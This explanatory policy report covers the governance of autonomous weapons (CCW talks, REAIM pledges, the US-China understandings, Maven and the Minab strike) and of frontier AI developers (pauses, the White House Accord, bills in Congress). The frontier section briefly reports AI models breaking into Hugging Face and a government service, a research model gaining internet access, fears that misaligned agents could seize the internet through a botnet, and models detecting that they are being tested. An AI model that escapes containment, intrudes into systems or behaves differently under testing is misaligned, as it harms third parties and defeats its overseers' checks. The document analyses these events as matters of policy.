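The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had deployed them widely. They have not banned a new type of weapon under the treaty since. The CCW has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

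According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, held informal meetings in each of the next three years, and set up a formal expert group in 2016. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the group had agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for defining the weapons and their use.

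Governments then had to decide whether to turn those elements into a treaty. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft by the end of 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted for a related UN resolution on 29 October.

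A review conference met in Geneva on 16 November to settle the question. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and by the end of the week most of the proposal had been removed. The table is based on Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a detailed account from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

| Date | What the text proposed |
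|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or some other instrument |
| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| 21 November, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 21 November, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

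The members adopted the last version. The expert group will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia can each block that decision too.

Accounts differ on who caused the conference to fail. JURIST blames opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, cites only Russian objections. Both accounts may be accurate. Russia reportedly made the final objections, to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Løvold writes that American diplomats had also been weakening the text since at least September.

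The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Russia's argument has some merit, because the law forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers, whatever the weapon. Most governments at the conference replied that the law was not designed for automated decisions about targets. For instance, it requires commanders to take precautions before an attack but does not specify how much of that work they may leave to software.

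China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop once launched and that learn in ways people do not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted very little.

UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) was more critical, regretting that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

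Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now negotiate one outside the CCW. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. In 1997, after the CCW had failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, a group of governments wrote a separate treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Most countries joined, and the treaty helped to stigmatise the mines. But Russia later used them extensively in Ukraine, and five NATO members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) then withdrew from the treaty, the last of them by February 2026. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence countries without dangerous neighbours, but any member that feared attack by a non-member would probably face the same pressure to leave.

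### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also made promises that are not legally binding, many of them at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. The promises commonly include testing systems properly, training their users and keeping people responsible for the results.

| Declaration | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
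| US political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 countries | Yes | No |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

The United States and China have supported the same declaration on military AI only once, and neither joined the latest one. In A Coruña, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves more than their adversaries would. The declarations do little to resolve that dilemma because they include no way to verify compliance.

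Government pledges on military AI can improve safety among governments that already want to act carefully. Armies that agree on how to test targeting software can share their results, and an officer who wants more testing can point to the government's pledge. But most of the governments that support these pledges are not racing each other.

### From nuclear launch to "major" military actions

The United States and China have made more progress in direct talks. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia joined neither statement.

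The Lima statement covers only one decision. It does not restrict AI in early warning, in choosing targets for nuclear missiles, or in conventional weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles. As far as is publicly known, neither government had to change its forces to comply. Neither offered the other a way to verify compliance.

Trump and Xi discussed military use of AI more broadly in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on television the next day, and later official comments have not added details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. In the same interview, he put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

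These are three different rules. A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile might break a rule about "any" military decision, but probably not one about "major" actions. If a general approves an invasion and then sends thousands of drones to choose their own targets, the narrowest rule would allow it, because the general was involved when the operation began.

"Major" could refer to the number of people at risk, the type of weapon, or whether an attack crosses a border. The two governments might disagree most about small incidents that could grow into a war, such as a collision between drones near Taiwan. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every target, approves the operation as a whole, or watches a screen and can stop the operation.

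Established policies use other phrases that are almost as flexible. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets a commander rely on automation when speed matters. The Red Cross wants "meaningful human control", which is stricter, though supporters of the phrase still disagree about how much control is meaningful.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly said how it would know whether the other was complying. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. American officials announced this limit with China in the same week that American diplomats resisted a binding one at the UN in Geneva. An oral understanding was probably easier to accept because each government could interpret it for itself.

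Vague understandings can be useful if officials later define the terms. American and Chinese officers could start with a list of cases, such as a ship's automated gun, a drone swarm and a cyberattack on a power grid, and say which they think require human approval. Even if they disagreed on half the cases, each side would be less likely to misread the other in a crisis.

### Maven and the school in Minab

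The United States already had people in its targeting process when it attacked Iran in 2026, so the war is a practical test of what a rule requiring human involvement would achieve. The US Maven system began in 2017 as a project to analyse drone video. The current version, built by the software company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence and helps officers choose and assign targets. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using Maven could match the efficiency of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

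The United States and Israel began the war with Iran on 28 February. Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so the public cannot tell how much each factor contributed, or whether AI contributed at all.

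Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). A regulator can require a hospital to report when its AI harms a patient, so that the developer can correct the model, but military secrecy can keep a developer from learning that anything went wrong.

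Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds, a pace that allows careful review if several officers work at once. If each target needed ten minutes of attention, seven officers working at any given time could review them all. At two hours per target, about 83 would be needed.

The information those officers can check targets against matters more, because an extra person adds little protection without independent information. Suppose that one in 100 suggested targets is a mistake and that officers catch nine mistakes out of ten. They would then approve one mistaken strike per 1,000 suggestions. If they check each target against the same outdated map that led to the suggestion, they may catch none of the mistakes and approve ten mistaken strikes per 1,000.

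Speed also increases total harm even if the error rate stays the same. An army that uses software to attack ten times as many targets a day would then make ten times as many mistakes.

An earlier and better-documented accident shows how people can defer to a machine. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The battery's crew were "involved" in the decision to fire by any ordinary standard, but they had only about a minute to make it. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet.

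Automation is not necessarily worse than people working alone. Good software might have compared new satellite images of Minab with old records and warned that the site was a school. If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, better data could have mattered more than another human approval. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the strike if, as Amodei said, a person made the final decision.

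A useful military rule would specify what a person must do before approving a strike suggested by an AI system. It could require recent evidence of who is in a building, a second source that does not depend on the first, and enough time to reject the suggestion. A government can adopt such a rule without waiting for its rivals, because killing civilians by mistake rarely helps to win a war. Competition still creates pressure to weaken the rule when officers believe an enemy will move first.

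### Checking limits on software

Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but they cannot see whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire, because the same drone may be able to operate either way. An army could show inspectors a version that waits for approval and load different software after they leave. Letting inspectors read the code would reveal how the weapon recognises targets, and an enemy could use this to hide from it.

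In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Armies would keep records showing that a person had approved each attack, and would give an international body a short digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone alters the record. After a suspicious attack, the body could ask for the original record and check it against the fingerprint.

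This would make it harder to invent an approval afterwards, but it would not show whether the officer thought about the decision or merely pressed a button, and a government could refuse to produce the record. The system would be more useful for investigating one disputed strike than for proving that an entire army follows the rules.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting what outsiders can observe more easily, such as a weapon's physical characteristics or behaviour. Governments could agree, for example, not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines. Russia would be unlikely to accept this, since it has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. Observers can also sometimes recognise autonomy in combat, such as when drones keep hitting moving targets even though jamming has cut the radio links needed to steer them.

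How much checking an agreement needs depends on how much a government would gain by cheating. Using the same formula as for inspections of AI training, cheating does not pay if the chance of detection is greater than

$$\frac{G}{G+L},$$

where $G$ is the gain from undetected cheating and $L$ is the loss from being caught. A government has little reason to let software launch its nuclear weapons, since a false alarm could destroy its own country. If $G$ is a tenth of $L$, a 9 percent chance of detection is enough. Autonomous drones that keep working despite jamming may decide a battle. If $G$ is four times $L$, the chance of detection must exceed 80 percent, and no known method of inspecting software comes close to guaranteeing that.

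A promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons is easiest to keep when both governments expect their leaders to survive long enough to decide whether to retaliate. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want a system that can retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter, to send launch orders if its commanders were dead, though a few officers in a bunker reportedly still had to take part.

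### Could narrow rules slow the military competition?

Some evidence suggests that rivals can agree on narrow military rules. The United States and China agreed on a rule for nuclear launch decisions while restricting each other's trade, and CCW members banned blinding lasers without first settling their other disputes. Neither agreement required armies to give up much that they wanted. Rules are much harder to negotiate when they affect weapons that armies expect to use, as happened in Geneva. Activists quoted by ABC News say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, so governments may have less time to agree than their two-year timetable suggests.

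The available agreements would mainly reduce harm. Human control of nuclear weapons lowers the chance that a software error starts a nuclear war, which would be very valuable even if it changed nothing else. Time for human review could also give leaders a chance to keep a skirmish from spreading. But no current agreement limits how many autonomous weapons a country builds, how good they are or how much it spends on them. Like the 1963 nuclear test ban, a rule requiring human approval could make an arms race less dangerous without stopping it.

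A rule requiring a person in every decision could shift the competition towards systems that help officers approve attacks faster, because governments would have a strong incentive to buy software that prepares each decision in seconds. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit the speed of the whole process, perhaps by requiring a minimum delay before certain attacks. Armies might accept a delay for attacks on fixed targets, such as buildings, where a few more minutes seldom matter, but they would not accept one for missile defence.

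Military demand also increases the reward for winning the race between frontier developers. In the example of two racing developers, hospitals and banks reduced the danger by refusing to buy from an unsafe winner. A defence ministry that feared its rival would be more likely to buy the stronger model even if the developer was unsafe. Requiring an officer to approve the model's suggestions would not reduce what the ministry would pay for it.

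## Rules aimed at the developers of the most capable models

Rules for hospitals, banks and armies do not cover a model while it is being trained or while only its developer uses it. Two alarming incidents in 2026 happened at that stage, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and entered an Australian government service.

Some people therefore want to treat frontier development as a sector of its own. Although it is not a field of use like medicine, it resembles a regulated industry in that fewer than a dozen companies do it and an accident at one of them could harm people who never bought anything from it. A bank's collapse can also harm people who aren't its customers, so some banking rules protect customers from bad loans, while others keep banks from collapsing and damaging the rest of the economy. Supervisors who enforce the rules against collapse sometimes work inside the bank,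 and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites them as a precedent for AI.

In that September essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

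A law would have to define which companies belong to the sector. The European Union sets the boundary by the amount of computation used to train a model. The Trump administration's voluntary framework covers general models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. That definition keeps up with progress, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a regulator that wants to approve training runs in advance needs a rough substitute such as the amount of computation.

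### What a frontier regulator could do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and "pacing the frontier", which means giving safety work time to keep up. The main mechanisms could detect different problems.

| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
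|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The developer explains what its model could do and why its safeguards are good enough | The developer is judging itself |
| Outside testing | Independent experts try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model | Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test |
| Evaluators inside the company | Outsiders see training, internal plans and incidents as they happen | The company may limit what they publish |
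| Power to block | The government stops a training run or a release | Officials may be slow, mistaken or political |
| Required wait | A much stronger model may not help to build its successor for a set period | Older models can carry on with the work |

Anthropic has already tried inside evaluators. In October it gave six people from the nonprofit METR employee-like access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

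METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows why access to internal data matters. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

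The redactions may do less damage than they seem to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it harder to keep pacing when they can hide their best systems from each other. A rival needs to know how fast Anthropic is moving, not how it does so. METR published an estimate of that speed, though the rival has to take METR's word for it.

The US government has already blocked AI models without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026, it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. The same month, President Trump signed an order that lets the government, with the developer's consent, vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. He had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead,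 Newsday (2026) reported.

The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. A group of organisations asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules. Publication would also help developers, who cannot design a model to pass review without knowing the criteria for blocking it. A company that doesn't know the criteria might even keep its strongest models private, where a rule about release would not apply.

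### How a required wait would work

To limit recursive self-improvement, Amodei suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Suppose that the first new model takes $T$ months to build, that each model halves the time for its successor, and that developers must wait $w$ months between one model and the next. The time needed for $n$ generations is

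$$2T\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right) + (n-1)w.$$

If $T$ is six months and there is no wait, ten generations take 12 months, and the tenth takes less than nine hours. A wait of two and a half months barely slows the first two generations, which take 11.5 months instead of 9, but all ten now take more than 34 months. The first term of the formula never exceeds $2T$, while the second grows with each generation, so a fixed wait slows development most when development is fastest.

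Chip shortages would probably stop the real times from halving so neatly. The formula assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait, but a developer could continue that work with its older models. A regulator would also have to define "much stronger", or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

A limit on computing power for research would have to be severe to gain as much time. In Gan's model, cutting a laboratory's share of computing power for capability research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to about 22 months. The slowed laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage, which makes up for much of the cut.

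### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Most distinctive feature | Status |
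|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | A wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | An essay |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, since revised |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

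The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, but it would go beyond his five principles by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Liability would make a company take into account more of the harm that its speed could cause to others, though no company could pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

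Under the MONITOR Act, every developer would need the same approval before releasing a model for sale. That requirement alone would not restrain a company that kept a model for its own research, which is the use that worries Amodei most. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would have no binding federal standard to meet in advance, so the regulator would have to act case by case.

Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole takeoff period at full speed in the AI Futures Project's worked example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

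If a regulator did start in time, the AI Futures Project thinks it could achieve a lot. The group's example includes a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan reports, and uses as an input, an estimate that this regime would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. The estimate is the forecasters' judgement, so it is not evidence that such a regime would work.

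### What the White House Accord commits companies to

The main American agreement on frontier development so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The document itself has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

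- Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
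- An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above.

The first layer covers training, which sector rules do not. But the auditor's task is to check whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company with weak controls could pass if they work as intended. The clause on auditors also doesn't guarantee them the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic, although Amodei describes the Accord as advocating "similar steps".

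The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which might eventually give auditors firmer criteria. The Accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. It leaves legislation for later, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

This suited an administration that would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as the vice president made clear at the event, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to self-regulation that still leaves questions unanswered. The journalist Basu (2026) was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summing up its terms as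 "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The Accord does not mention how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model each laboratory gains as much from speed as before and the race does not slow. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change that incentive.

The Accord could still make development safer if audits led companies to do more safety work. Gan tests a generous version of this effect, in which every laboratory raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further, but the laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance is about 4 percent.

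The first of those results depends on an odd feature of the model. A laboratory that spends 25 percent of its computing power on safety and 75 percent on capability has none left for its customers. Gan's laboratories accept this because they care only about the value of the company after takeoff. Real companies need revenue and would probably not speed up as much, so stronger safety requirements might reduce the danger more than Gan finds. The Accord, however, does not require companies to spend any set share of their computing power on safety.

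### Pauses and delays in 2026

Individual companies have gone further than the Accord. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what has changed since. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes address the kind of failure that led to the pause, so the pause probably did more to reduce harm than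 to slow the race.

Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's complaint that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage. Less than four weeks after training resumed, its best model was still almost level with Anthropic's, but a delay in training would mostly affect later models.

No incident prompted Anthropic's restraint. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, about a fifth of the wait Amodei wants the law to require.

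The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If so, each week of delay gains only 8 to 12 hours, presumably in part because Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model and could be well off, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the postponement to approach the length of the delay.

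The estimate does not count what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Better security against theft would be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. But the delay does almost nothing to slow the race. In Gan's model too, restraint by one laboratory does much less than a rule for all of them.

Amodei expects restraint to spread by example, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Some recent evidence supports this. In mid-November, a month after Anthropic described METR's new access, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. But by then OpenAI had also signed the Accord and had just suffered an embarrassing breach, either of which could explain the decision. Evaluators also slow a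 developer down very little, and nobody has yet shown that a company will copy a rival's delay.

### Who would benefit from a speed limit

The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported Amodei's September proposal. His November plan was received coldly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

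In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that commercial competition makes the risks of AI worse and that governments should regulate it. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and concludes that the industry should not be left to police itself.

The usual worry about regulatory capture, that small competitors cannot afford to comply, matters less here because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay for an audit, and a high threshold would exempt everyone else. A speed limit could still protect the leader, because, as Gan notes, laboratories that all slow down equally still arrive in the same order. A required wait would therefore tend to preserve whatever lead a company had when the law took effect.

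A government might accept this advantage for the sake of safety, particularly since the leader changes often. It could also reduce the advantage by letting its own evaluators decide when a wait applies, instead of relying on standards that the largest companies wrote together.

Competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, and Gan mentions concerns that even the Accord's regular meetings could do so. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. A law that set the pace of development would remove much of this legal risk and answer Karpf's objection better than a voluntary accord does.

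### The lead over China

American developers lead Chinese ones by an average of seven months. If a rule made American developers wait two and a half months and Chinese developers kept their present speed, three such waits would use up that lead.

Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work without giving up the American lead. But he writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. A year or two is longer than the lead, so his plan would work only if Chinese progress slowed or China agreed to it.

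Amodei would keep the controls on chips while negotiating. IFP, an American think tank, likewise recommends extending the US lead to gain time and leverage for managing automated AI research. It would tighten controls on chip-making equipment and fund research on verification, including a data centre built so that outsiders could check everything it does. But controls may make China less willing to accept inspections, as Beijing's reaction to the September essay suggested.

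The objection is weaker if Chinese progress depends heavily on distilling American models, and it hardly applies to rules that cause little delay. Evaluators can work inside a company while it trains a model, and protecting the model's weights against theft helps keep the lead.

### Rules for a model with thousands of uses

Wang and colleagues object that rules on general models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because the uses of a model have little in common. A legislature can also confuse generative models with other kinds of AI. A New York bill, for example, defines AI broadly as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, yet its provisions on the theft of model weights are clearly meant for generative models.

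This is a good argument against using a model's size to regulate job discrimination or bad legal advice, but it is less persuasive against rules on a developer's internal practices. A regulator can check whether the company monitors its training runs, protects the weights and keeps untested models off the internet without knowing what customers will do with the finished model. The regulator would consider computing power only when deciding which companies to inspect. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited.

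Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators look at the whole chain that leads to a harm. For a cyberattack by an escaped model, that chain begins with the developer and may include no other company before the victim.

### How frontier rules fit with sector rules

Frontier rules would complement sector rules, because each covers what the other misses. A frontier regulator could establish that a model will not help build a biological weapon and that its developer can shut it down, but it would not know whether an acne service prescribes the right cream. The medical regulator can test that service but has no authority over the model's training run.

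A frontier regulator could also be the central body that tests general models for sector regulators and collects their incident reports. It could set a minimum level of safety for developers, which sector regulators usually cannot do.

The main risk in this arrangement is that each regulator assumes the other has checked. A hospital might take federal approval of a general model as proof that the model is fit for diagnosis. A law could prevent this by stating what the approval covers. In aviation, for example, an aircraft's certificate does not cover the airline, which must obtain its own.

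This arrangement leaves a gap when a developer publishes a model's weights. A frontier regulator can act before the release, but afterwards only the rules on particular uses still apply, and those rules do not cover someone who runs the model at home for a purpose that no sector regulator supervises.
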